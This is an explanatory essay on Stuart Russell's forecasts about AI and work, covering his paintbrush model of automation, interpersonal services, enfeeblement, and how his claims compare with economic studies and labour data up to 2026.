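# Stuart Russell on AI and employment in "Human Compatible" and the 2021 Reith Lectures

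## What did Russell say about AI and work, and where?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since the 1980s and founded its Center for Human-Compatible AI, where researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,500 universities. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, he argued that AI will eventually do most of what people now call work. He expects most of the remaining jobs to be in services that people provide to one another, and he warns that people who leave their civilisation to machines may lose the ability to run it.

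Russell admits that employment is not his field. In the book he calls himself "by no means qualified to opine" on what is essentially a matter for economists, but he suspects it is too important to leave entirely to them. His interest grew out of the question "What if we succeed?", the title of the closing chapter in the textbook's first edition in 1994. He told Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that at the time he thought AI capable of posing any risk was a very long way off. He began to take the question seriously during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014. Most of his work on it since then concerns control, but AI that succeeded in Russell's sense would match people at every task, including those employers pay them to do.

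Economists also pushed Russell towards the subject. In 2015 he went to his first Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, and attended a dinner that was supposed to be about the "new digital economy". In an interview that the Forum later transcribed, he recalled that one distinguished economist after another, including several Nobel laureates, stood up and asked to talk instead about AI and unemployment, which they called the biggest economic problem in the world. Their remedies impressed him less, and the one he recalls is private unemployment insurance.

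### Four terms

Russell uses *general-purpose AI* to mean AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, any intellectual task at least as well as people. Other writers call it human-level AI, superintelligent AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Russell says he chose his term because it sounds a little less threatening than "superintelligent". Such a system might draft contracts in the morning, then learn bookkeeping from scratch and be keeping a firm's books by the evening.

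In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes described *technological unemployment*, the job loss that comes when labour-saving technology outpaces the discovery of new uses for labour. Russell estimates that three or four million people pick goods from shelves and bins in half-automated warehouses. If robots took over the picking and nobody found other work for the pickers, that would be technological unemployment.

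Economists weigh this against *compensation effects*, the ways automation creates demand for labour elsewhere, for example by lowering prices and leaving people more to spend. If self-driving cars lower taxi fares, passengers may spend the savings in restaurants, which then hire more cooks.

Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a task when they give up less than others to do it, even if another person could do every task better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does well to hire one, because each hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. The secretary has the comparative advantage in typing despite being worse at both jobs. Russell uses the term more loosely. In the interview he says people have a "comparative advantage" over machines in knowing what it is like to hit your thumb with a hammer or to lose a parent, and he plainly means that people are better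 at this outright.

### The book, the workshops, the lecture and the interview

Russell discusses AI and work most fully in *Human Compatible*. Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", covers jobs directly after autonomous weapons, under the heading "Eliminating Work as We Know It", and then turns to other roles that machines might usurp, such as carer, parole officer and manager (pp. 113–131). His warning about dependence comes much later, at the end of chapter 10, the book's last (pp. 254–256), after he has imagined a world with working rules for safe AI.

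In the year the book came out, Russell proposed to Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the World Economic Forum's work on AI, that they put economists and science-fiction writers in a room together. He thought the writers could imagine worlds that people would want their children to live in, but that the economies of those worlds did not make sense. Economists could spot the bad incentives but did not invent anything themselves. The pandemic moved the plan online. According to the World Economic Forum's *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021), Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée, a fellow member of the Forum's Global AI Council, launched the project in April 2020. More than 150 people took part, including the novelists Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons, and they disagreed about what would count as work in the future. Interviews with 14 leading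 economists followed, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, and Russell led the final report with the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind. That report, the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), came out on 22 November. Its stated concerns are that AI could deepen inequality and deny more and more people a sense of purpose.

Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's flagship annual lecture series, that same autumn. He was the first computer scientist to do so, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) announced in October. He gave four lectures, on AI's place in human history, on warfare, on the economy and on human control, to audiences in Newcastle, Edinburgh, Manchester and London. The BBC recorded the third, "AI in the economy", at Edinburgh University and broadcast it on 15 December 2021.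 It broadcast the last a week later, according to *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

On 6 January 2022, three weeks after the Edinburgh lecture was broadcast, the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos released *Rise of the machines* (2022), an interview with Russell lasting just over an hour. One of the hosts had been listening to the Reith Lectures, and the interview covers many of the same topics. The transcript comes from speech-recognition software and may contain errors, but it records Russell's arguments that winter at length and in his own words. The World Economic Forum (2022) rereleased the interview as a video in June.

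### The three claims

Russell holds that machines will do most work. In *Human Compatible*, he begins with routine physical and mental labour, which he defines broadly to include long-haul trucking, insurance underwriting, customer service, parts of legal practice, and the kind of programming that firms already outsource. Later in the book, he supposes an economy in which machines produce the great majority of goods and services with very little human supervision. In the 2022 interview, he describes the work machines will do as "pretty much everything we currently call work".

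Russell expects people to turn then to interpersonal services, such as tutoring, therapy, coaching and care, that only people can provide or that customers prefer people to provide. He does not think this shift will go well by itself. Many of these jobs pay badly today, and he wants decades of research and training to turn them into respected professions. He discusses universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every adult regardless of work or means, but suspects that most people would also want something useful to do.

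Russell also warns that dependence on machines may enfeeble people, who would lose knowledge, skill and autonomy as machines run things for them. He illustrates this with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) and the film *WALL-E*. Every generation so far has had to teach the next how to keep civilisation going, because books can store knowledge but cannot act on it. Russell fears that once machines act on that knowledge, the practical reason for teaching it will disappear.

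### What the lecture contained

The account of the Edinburgh lecture below is based on the BBC's two programme descriptions and one published summary. All quotations from the lecture come from that summary.

The BBC introduces the threat to jobs as one of the most concerning issues that AI raises on its Radio 4 page, *AI in the economy* (2021). It says economists' forecasts range from rosy scenarios in which people and AI work as a team to dystopian ones in which most people have no place in the economy. It also asks whether Keynes was right that people were born to "strive", and what they will do if machines carry out much of the work. That wording somewhat oversimplifies Keynes's view. In *Human Compatible*, Russell presents Keynes as believing that striving is a habit bred into ordinary people over countless generations, and that it would gradually fade. Russell himself argues that striving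 is part of being human.

The World Service described the same lecture differently. The BBC's *AI in the economy* (2021) describes Russell as trying to untangle the competing forecasts and pinpoint the comparative advantages that people may keep over machines. It also reports his recommendation, which it calls perhaps counter-intuitive, to invest more in the humanities and the arts, leading to higher status and pay for professions based on interpersonal services. Russell makes a similar plea in the book, but there he asks for a science of the human mind and of happiness, modelled on the science behind orthopaedic surgery, and mentions art and literature mainly as things that people might help one another to enjoy.

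The most specific account of this lecture is *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, from the World Socialist Movement, a political organisation with its own view of capitalism. The writer calls the account "quick and sketchy". According to this summary, Russell took up Keynes's idea of technological unemployment and rejected the view of classical economists that it was a Luddite fantasy, using an analogy about paintbrushes that is also in the book. He granted a "wealth effect", one of the compensation effects, by which automation makes things cheaper, but he expected general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment". On inequality, he said he didn't "know any near-term solution other than redistribution". A socialist reviewer had reason to pick out that last line, and the summary does not record what kind of redistribution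 Russell had in mind. The rest of the summary is consistent with the book and the interview. Neither the BBC nor the World Socialist Movement mentions enfeeblement in connection with this lecture, so this report relies on the book and the interview for that claim.

### Russell's dates in 2019–2022

Russell gave only loose dates for these changes, and his dates did not always refer to the same change. In "Human Compatible", he called it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within the next few decades machines would do essentially all routine labour more cheaply than people.

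The lecture and the interview deal with general-purpose AI, which is much harder to achieve. The World Socialist Movement reports that he told the Edinburgh audience that most experts think it a "plausible outcome within the next few decades". On Radio Davos he said that most experts consider it very likely by the end of the century, with a median estimate of "around 2045". He put himself "a little more on the conservative side" because he thought the problem was harder than people suppose and expected it to need several Einsteins. He also quoted with approval an estimate of between five and 500 years by John McCarthy, a founder of the field.

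Russell even gave two different figures for the expert median, and neither is strong evidence. In November 2021, Russell and Susskind (2021) had cited a survey of leading computer scientists whose median answer was a 50% chance within 45 years. Counted from 2021, that is 2066, about twenty years later than the figure Russell gave on the podcast in January.

He was firmer that AI would affect jobs before general-purpose AI arrived. Each advance widens the range of tasks that machines can do. In the interview, he said that better machine vision could by itself affect 500 million jobs, through self-driving vehicles, farm robots and warehouse picking, and that machines that understood language could affect another 500 million. At the time he judged general-purpose AI "not very close". ChatGPT appeared later that year, and his forecast about language stopped being hypothetical much sooner than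 the one about vision.

### What he has said since

On 4 December 2025 Russell appeared on the popular British podcast The Diary Of CEO, in the episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). Four days later, *Massive Job Cut Claim* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported that Russell now described AI systems as already encroaching on "pretty much everything we currently call work". The same phrase had been used in 2022 to describe a future to plan for.

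Kanchwala's headline describes AI cutting 80% of jobs. Russell's quoted words are narrower and carry no date. They describe a scenario in which governments, it seems, suddenly find themselves staring "80 percent unemployment in the face". Automating 80% of today's jobs would produce 80% unemployment only if compensation effects created no new work. The podcast's makers put the year 2030 in the episode's title and promised in their notes to explain how AGI could replace humans by then, but Russell gave no such date when he spoke to a German newspaper less than two months later.

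That interview, in Handelsblatt (2026), is the best guide to his recent view of when AGI might arrive. He thinks language models, even with newer reasoning methods built on them, are probably not enough for AGI, and that the field still needs new ideas. His gut feeling was that there was a 25% chance the breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst, and a 75% chance the bubble would burst first, because AI revenue at its present level could not justify what companies were spending. He did not say when the bubble might burst, so his estimate cannot be turned into a year. Still, it is a large shift from 2022, when he leaned towards a date later than 2045.

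Russell was sceptical about AI's effects on jobs so far. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had tried to replace its customer service entirely with AI. Russell said it dismissed its staff, then hired people again six months later because the system did not work. Experiments in software had found productivity gains of 20 or 30 per cent, but many came from companies with an interest in the result, and some independent studies found that programmers thought they were working faster when they were not. Those studies tested tools from 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved a great deal since. Russell expected productivity gains to come. He said whether they would reduce employment depended on the industry, because in a saturated market higher productivity does not increase demand, so firms need fewer people.

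Russell's list of exposed occupations has grown and now includes better-paid jobs. He told Handelsblatt that much of the modern economy, including his own job and the interviewer's, is "language in, language out", and that all of it becomes vulnerable as error rates fall. In 2022 the replacement of taxi drivers, who number more than 25 million worldwide, was still a prospect, but he could now point to whole streets of driverless cars in San Francisco. In 2019 he used orthopaedic surgeons as his model of a profession that is well paid because its knowledge works. According to Kanchwala, he now imagines a robot learning surgery "in seven seconds".

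Russell's view of managers has changed the most. In the book he allowed that putting machines in charge of companies "may seem far-fetched", since they could not yet sustain a long conversation or judge a merger. In 2026 he expected that, once AGI existed, shareholders would demand that a company replace its chief executive because a competitor had already done so. The book lists executive coaches among the people whose interpersonal work will last, though that work depends on companies keeping human executives. Russell mentioned that a rule allowing only humans to practise certain professions could stop the process. He and his interviewer agreed that politics would be the first profession to secure that protection.

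## Why does Russell expect machines to take over most work?

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would have no use for servants. Russell quotes the passage in *Human Compatible* because he thinks everyone accepts its immediate point, that an employer who finds a mechanical way to do a job needs fewer people to do it. People disagree about what happens next. Optimists expect compensation effects to make up for the lost jobs, as they did after earlier industrial revolutions. Pessimists reply that this time machines will do the new jobs too. Russell sides with the pessimists about the long run. But he grants that automation often raises employment first, and he uses housepainting to explain why.

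### From one hair to a hundred robots

In Russell's model, the width of a paintbrush stands for the degree of automation. With a brush one hair wide, about a tenth of a millimetre, painting a house would take thousands of person-years. Nobody could pay for that, so there are practically no housepainters. At one millimetre, a handful of painters might work on delicate murals in the royal palace, and at one centimetre the nobility start to order murals too. At ten centimetres, most homeowners can afford to have their houses painted inside and out, and thousands of painters find jobs. Up to this point, each wider brush has created work because more people can afford to hire painters.

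Rollers and spray guns, which Russell treats as a brush a metre wide, lower the price again. By then most people who want a painted house have one, and few will repaint every year just because the price has fallen, so the number of painters drops somewhat. Finally, one person manages a hundred painting robots, the equivalent of a brush a hundred metres wide. The robots finish a house in an hour, and very few painters are left.

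Russell thinks many industries follow a similar curve. He puts graffiti removal, environmental cleanup and housebuilding in poorer countries on the rising side, where robots could make it affordable to do work that now goes undone. He puts lift operators far down the falling side, and in the long run he expects technology to push most industries to that side.

His curve is a sketch without data, and for the mathematics he refers readers to the economist James Bessen. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from an industry in which L workers each produce an amount A, so that output is A × L. Competition passes savings on to customers, which makes the price p equal to the wage divided by A. If customers buy a quantity D(p) at that price, the industry needs

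L = D(p) / A

workers. Higher productivity therefore pulls employment in two directions. It lowers the price, which raises D(p), but it also means that each unit takes less labour. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. With wages fixed, a one per cent rise in productivity changes employment by ε − 1 per cent. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

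Suppose a hundred painters double their productivity and the price of painting halves. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant 2, customers order four times as much painting, and the trade needs 200 painters. If it is 0.5, orders rise by about 41%, and the trade needs only 71.

Bessen argues that the curve turns because people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a great deal for a first set of clothes and much less for cotton curtains. While cloth is expensive, most possible uses are priced out, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is cheap, few new uses remain. He estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the United States fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. During the nineteenth century cotton workers became nearly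 thirty times as productive, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, and the mills kept hiring. Employment fell later, with production jobs in broadwoven textiles dropping from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of trade.

This is good support for the shape of Russell's curve, at least in manufacturing, but weaker support for his forecast. Bessen limits his analysis to the next ten or twenty years and concludes, fairly hopefully, that faster progress creates jobs faster where demand is elastic and AI does only part of the work. He also found that, of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only the lift operator, which Russell uses as an example, had disappeared largely because of automation.

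The equation also assumes that every unit of output needs some human labour, however little, so it stops being useful in the case that interests Russell most. The hundred robots still have a human manager, but general-purpose AI could manage them too, and then employment would be zero regardless of demand. Bessen accepts that if machines completely replace people in an occupation, demand no longer affects employment in it.

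### Where the lost jobs go

Bessen's equation covers one industry at a time, but most compensation effects occur elsewhere in the economy. For example, people are needed to build the painting robots. Russell answers that this must take far fewer people than the robots replace, because otherwise the robots would cost more than the painters and nobody would buy them. This assumes that robot builders earn about as much as painters. If they earned much less, a factory could employ more people than its robots replace and still charge less than the painters. Cheaper painting also leads people to repaint more often, but the curve already includes that effect.

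The important effect is on other sectors, where households spend what they save on painting. Russell accepts it and says only that attempts to measure such effects have been "generally inconclusive".

Russell cites a more conclusive study on the same pages, *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018). In it, Autor and Salomons followed 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that additional labour and capital do not explain. An industry's own boom could distort this figure, so they used the progress of the same industry in other countries.

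Over the 37 years, progress reduced employment in the industries where it happened by about 8%. Industries that bought cheaper or better supplies from them hired workers, which added about 13 log points to total employment (a log point is close to one per cent when changes are small). Higher incomes and spending added about 11 more, and a small effect on suppliers added two. The net gain was about 18 log points, or a little under 20%.

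Russell quotes a newspaper's summary of the study by Autor and Salomons. The summary, from Eduardo Porter's February 2019 article in the New York Times, said that jobs had fallen "in every single industry that introduced technologies to enhance productivity". WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, reprinted the article as *Tech is splitting the U.S. workforce in two*. Russell omits Porter's next sentence, which explains that other industries "picked up the slack", so total employment did not fall. Porter's summary was also too strong, because Autor and Salomons estimated an average effect and the declines they describe are relative to other industries.

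Their results on pay support Russell much more. Labour's share is the part of the value an economy produces that goes to workers, with most of the rest going to the owners of capital. Autor and Salomons found that technical progress reduced this share by about 10% over the period, or six percentage points from an average of 67%, and that nothing elsewhere in the economy offset the loss. This fits well with Russell's claim that automation moves income from workers to owners, although the study covers all technical progress and cannot isolate automation. The link was also absent in the 1970s and appeared only in the 1980s.

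Autor and Salomons build on the economist William Baumol's old finding that labour moves from sectors where technology advances quickly to those where it lags. In their data, education, health and social work had virtually no measured productivity growth. These sectors could absorb workers because machines had not learned to do the work, which general-purpose AI, by definition, could learn. Forty years of job gains in some sectors offsetting losses in others are therefore strong evidence about technology that automates only some sectors, but much weaker evidence about technology that could automate them all.

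### The Great Decoupling

To show that workers are already losing out, Russell reproduces a chart of what Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee call the Great Decoupling in *The Second Machine Age*. American wages and productivity rose together from 1947 to 1973, but then wages stagnated while productivity roughly doubled.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how one measures pay. Russell's wage line covers only workers in goods-producing industries, while his productivity line covers a far larger part of the economy. Wages also leave out health insurance and other benefits, which have become a larger part of American pay. The gap is wider if economists adjust wages for consumer prices and output for the prices that producers receive, because consumer prices have risen faster. However, average pay includes the highest earners, whose pay has grown most, so it overstates how well the typical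 worker has done.

Labour's share avoids the problem of price indices, since it divides one sum of money by another in the same year. On Autor and Salomons's figures, it slipped in the United States in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s and fell steeply only after 2000, which does not match a break in 1973. Owners taking a larger share can therefore explain little of the gap that opened before 2000. Most of it must come from differences in pay among workers and differences between the measures. Autor and Salomons also cite work by Stansbury and Summers showing that pay still tends to grow faster when productivity does. The chart is a poor guide to how automation has affected wages, and Russell would have done better to rely on the labour-share results in the study he was already citing.

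### Horses, twins and the wage that is left

Russell argues that once machines do routine work more cheaply than people, wages will fall below the poverty line for anyone who cannot compete for the skilled jobs that remain. He compares such workers to horses. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines two horses discussing the internal combustion engine in 1900. One is confident that there will be new jobs for horses, as there were after the wheel and the plough. Instead, most horses became pet food. In Russell's account, mechanical transport had become cheaper than keeping a horse, so employers had no reason to pay even what it took to keep the animal alive.

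Russell finds support in a lecture by Summers (2014), a former US treasury secretary. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, whose title echoes Keynes, Summers thought it "may well be" that some categories of labour would be unable to earn a subsistence income. His claim is cautious and covers only some workers, but the mechanism is the one Russell describes.

The economist John Cochrane (2014) objected on his blog that low pay and joblessness are different things. American wages were very low in 1910, but men between 25 and 54 worked hard anyway because their families would otherwise not eat. Cochrane was asking why so many American men of that age had since stopped working, and he did not think low wages alone could explain it. His objection is sound against anyone who infers mass unemployment directly from falling wages. It has less force against the horse argument, since the men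 of 1910 could just about live on what they earned.

In the 2022 World Economic Forum interview, Russell asked how many people would keep their jobs if technology could give everyone on Earth a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thinks none would. He concludes that there must be something wrong with what economists long believed was a mathematical proof that technological unemployment was impossible. His description of economists' old view is fair. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Porter that by the standard view "the proposition that you can increase productivity and harm labor is bunkum".

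Economists can reply by appealing to comparative advantage. Imagine a machine that can draft 20 contracts or answer 20 letters in an hour, and a person who can draft one contract or answer five letters. If machine time is scarce, the person is like the surgeon's secretary, worse at both jobs but still worth hiring for the letters. Russell's twins would be scarce, since there is only one for each person. If there were more worthwhile work than the twins could do, people would still find work.

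The machine could answer the person's five letters in 15 minutes, so no employer will pay more for an hour of the person's time than for 15 minutes of the machine's. If machine time costs $40 an hour, the person can earn at most $10 an hour. If it falls to $1, the person can earn at most 25 cents. The work that comparative advantage can guarantee everyone may therefore pay too little to live on. AI is also worse for workers than the twins in one respect, because companies can copy software for as long as they can get the chips and electricity to run it.

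So Russell's conclusion is a little too strong, but his worry is sound. Cheap machines won't necessarily eliminate all work for people, but they can leave people without any work that pays a living wage.

*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that automation could benefit workers through lower prices and bottlenecks, but only if machines vastly outperform the people they replace. A machine slightly cheaper than a painter takes the painter's job but saves customers very little, whereas one a thousand times cheaper makes painting almost free, so even a small wage goes further. Bottlenecks help because the tasks that still need people become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper. This depends on such tasks existing. Innovation keeps creating new ones in economic models by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo,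 but not in those by Daniel Susskind, later Russell's co-author. Land, energy and housing may also stay expensive even if painting becomes very cheap.

### Tellers, underwriters and truckers

Russell supported his case with forecasts for particular occupations, several of which can now be compared with what happened. Defenders of technology often point to bank tellers, whose numbers in the United States roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010 despite the spread of cash machines. Russell replied that the population had grown by half in that period and the financial sector by over 400%. He added that about 100,000 tellers had lost their jobs since 2010 and that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected another 40,000 job losses by 2026.

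The Bureau of Labor Statistics was far too optimistic about tellers. In a forecast preserved in CareerPlanner's *Tellers*, it predicted that their jobs would fall 8% from 502,700 in 2016. The bureau's own *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, gives 339,200 jobs in 2025. About a third of the jobs had gone, nearly four times the predicted loss, with a year of the forecast period left. The bureau expects another 13% to go by 2035, as customers bank online, branches close, and video kiosks let one teller serve several places. Teller employment has risen and then fallen, as in Russell's curve.

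Russell cited a forecast that the number of insurance underwriters per head of population would fall by 13% between 2016 and 2026 as software took over applications. In absolute terms, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected a fall of 5% from 104,100, according to CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Insurance Underwriters*. But the number rose. The bureau's *Insurance Underwriters*, in an edition with pay figures for 2023, lists 125,500, about a fifth more than in 2016. The bureau still predicts a decline, now of 2%.

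Truck driving was Russell's main example. He wrote that the United States had about 3.5 million truck drivers and that the long-haul part of each journey would very likely "soon be autonomous". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* counts 2,235,100 in 2024, but this is a narrower category than Russell's, so the difference does not represent lost jobs. The bureau expects 4% more such drivers by 2034, slightly above the 3.1% growth it projects for all employment. Its record of forecasting jobs for tellers and underwriters is a reason not to rely on that number, but there is no sign yet of the collapse in trucking that people were predicting when Russell wrote.

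### Jobs in 2026

Russell's rule for white-collar work was that almost any job a company can outsource is a good candidate for automation, because outsourcing already means breaking the job into tasks that can be sent elsewhere. In a 2018 contest, software outscored experienced law professors at analysing standard nondisclosure agreements and finished two hundred times faster. Language models have since made much outsourced work far easier to automate, so if jobs disappear soon after they become easy to automate, the losses should be visible by now.

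Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports on a July 2026 assessment by Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

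Dario Amodei, the chief executive of McCrory's employer, disagrees with him. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people may expand the remaining 10% to fill their time and produce ten times as much, but in June 2026 he again warned of lasting job losses. The data so far give his original forecast little support, but they do not refute it, because most of the period it covers is still to come.

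McCrory's comparison could also miss the people Amodei is most worried about. Statisticians classify the unemployed by their last job, so a graduate who can't get a first job as a junior analyst isn't counted in the unemployment rate for analysts. A freeze on entry-level hiring could go on for some time before it affected that rate.

Some companies say that AI has let them cut staff. In early 2026 Jack Dorsey announced that his payments company Block would go from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools had reduced the number of people it needed, according to AI Frontiers. A chief executive's explanation doesn't prove the cause, since "we have adopted AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". Even if AI caused all the cuts, 4,000 jobs are a tiny fraction of an economy with some 170 million.

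Economists have a reasonable explanation for why the total effect is still small, which is largely the compensation effect working within a single firm. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that AI strongly replaces labour in individual tasks. Demand for an occupation falls when AI can do much of its work on average, but it falls less when AI's abilities are concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. Firms that adopted AI also became more productive and wanted more labour overall, which offset most of the loss.

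Radiology is an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, although American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whom the magazine quotes, describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that must be performed together. Russell's outsourcing rule applies to work that a company can split off, which is easy to automate, but a good deal of work is hard to split off.

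None of this directly tests Russell's claim about general-purpose AI. A bundle of tasks protects a worker only while it includes something the machine cannot do, and Russell describes a machine that can do or quickly learn every task. The figures do count against a version of the argument that Russell sometimes encourages, in which each new capability removes the jobs that depend on it "at a stroke". So far AI has mostly changed what people do at work. McCrory found no occupation in the US government's classification in which Claude handled every task. Stronger models have appeared since July, but the number of such occupations would have to rise a long way before labour statistics could provide much evidence about Russell's forecast.

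## Could interpersonal services employ most people?

In his 1930 essay describing technological unemployment, Keynes expected machines to leave people with the "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom from economic worry. He divided people into those who strive and those who enjoy. Strivers always work towards a later reward, and for them "jam is not jam unless it is a case of jam to-morrow". The others, whom Keynes called delightful, can take pleasure in things directly.

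In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses this distinction to judge UBI. Its advocates would fund it from value-added taxes or taxes on income from capital, and people could work for a higher standard of living without losing it. Supporters range from the free-market Adam Smith Institute to the Green Party. Russell has doubts because he thinks UBI rests on the assumption that most people are of the delightful kind. In his view, lasting fulfilment usually comes from pursuing a purpose in the face of obstacles, as in climbing Everest rather than reaching the top by helicopter.

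This is a good argument for effort, but not obviously for jobs. People can climb mountains without an employer, and most who climb Everest pay a great deal to do it. Russell partly concedes the point when he says future generations may wonder why anyone worried about "work". He describes an economy of interpersonal services in case attitudes to work are slow to change.

The participants in the Positive AI Economic Futures project split along similar lines, according to Russell and Susskind's summary for the World Economic Forum. One camp thought that people without traditional jobs could explore, volunteer or improve themselves, and usually wanted some form of UBI to support them. The other called UBI an admission of failure, because it implies that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. This camp expected most people to work in interpersonal services. Russell and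 Susskind did not choose between the two, but concluded that either future would need a radical change in education and science, and a fair distribution of the gains from automation.

The project described six scenarios, none of which Russell and Susskind considered clearly achievable or desirable. In one, UBI covers basic needs and people find meaning in unpaid activities, although the World Economic Forum's report warns that some might find such a life meaningless and lose interest in education. In another, machines take over unsafe and boring tasks while people move into jobs with more human contact, but AI could instead make jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets. In a third, society taxes automation where necessary to keep up the demand for workers. In a fourth, a global tax regime or better unemployment insurance spreads the wealth, because otherwise a few billionaires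 might end up owning all the significant assets. Better unemployment insurance had not impressed Russell as a remedy at Davos. Of the other two, one relies on reforming large companies and the other on retraining.

### What people could still sell

Russell has little faith in retraining people for technical jobs. The world may need five or ten million data scientists and robot engineers, he writes, but a billion or so jobs are at risk. Everyone already has the experience of being human. People have the same kind of nervous system, so anyone who has come bottom of the class knows how it feels for someone else.

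Russell gives another example in *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, a McKinsey Global Institute interview with James Manyika. Someone who writes a joke can read it and see whether it is funny. A machine could learn to tell jokes from non-jokes by training on five million of each, but it would not find anything funny. Manyika suggested that automated systems might show empathy better than people. Russell replied that part of what he values is "that you actually care, not that you appear to care".

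Russell dislikes calling interpersonal services "caring professions", because the phrase makes the people who receive care sound helpless. He argues that everyone needs help with what Keynes called "the art of life itself", in which Russell includes learning to appreciate music, gardening, conversation or video games.

Much of this work pays badly. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Russell said that parents pay a babysitter $5 an hour plus food, but pay an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000 an hour to fix a broken leg. He explained that the surgeon knows how to do the job, thanks to centuries of research and years of training, while the babysitter doesn't really.

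He therefore wants a science of how one person can improve another's life. Experts, he says, still argue over something as basic as how to teach children to read. Practitioners trained in the new science would include "life architects", who would help people plan the overall shape of their lives, and specialists in curiosity or resilience. Russell regrets that nobody started on this long ago.

Russell wants methods that work in "consistent, predictable ways", but if a college can teach a method to thousands of trainees, general-purpose AI can probably learn it too. Tutoring is on his list of jobs for people, yet he says in the interview with Manyika that even fairly simple AI tutoring tools have proved very effective. The science might well make people happier, but it would protect jobs only where customers care who helps them, not just whether the help works.

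Russell sees part of this danger, which is why he opposes machines that imitate people. If being human is people's main selling point, he writes, making imitation humans "seems like a bad idea". He quotes Alan Turing, who hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape and compared the likely results to artificial flowers. Russell worries that a lifelike robot appeals directly to people's emotions, whatever they know about it. They would find it easier to switch off a squat grey box than an android, even if the box protested, and an android that only appeared to care might confuse or disturb the small children it looked after. He suggests giving robots four legs and two arms, like a centaur. In 2019 he was thinking mostly about bodies and faces, but chatbots have since become serious competitors at offering sympathy through text alone.

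### Do people prefer people?

When readers don't know who wrote a sympathetic message, they tend to prefer those written by AI. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. In one of their four experiments, trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies and GPT-4 wrote the others. On a five-point scale of compassion, GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher when readers did not know the source and 0.38 points higher when the replies were labeled.

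Labels also matter to people receiving sympathy, for reasons that Russell would recognise. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote every reply, but participants who were told that a person had written theirs found the replies more empathic and supportive. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when replies mainly showed understanding, but it mattered when they emphasised caring about participants or sharing their feelings. Some participants chose to wait for a person to read their story even though they would get no reply.

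A company might try to combine the strengths of machines and people by having a machine write the words and a person sign them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, which compared replies by ChatGPT and physicians on an online forum, found that participants gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's replies when they believed a physician had written them. But customers might suspect that a machine was involved, and Rubin and colleagues found that participants thought a reply was less empathic when they suspected the person had used AI.

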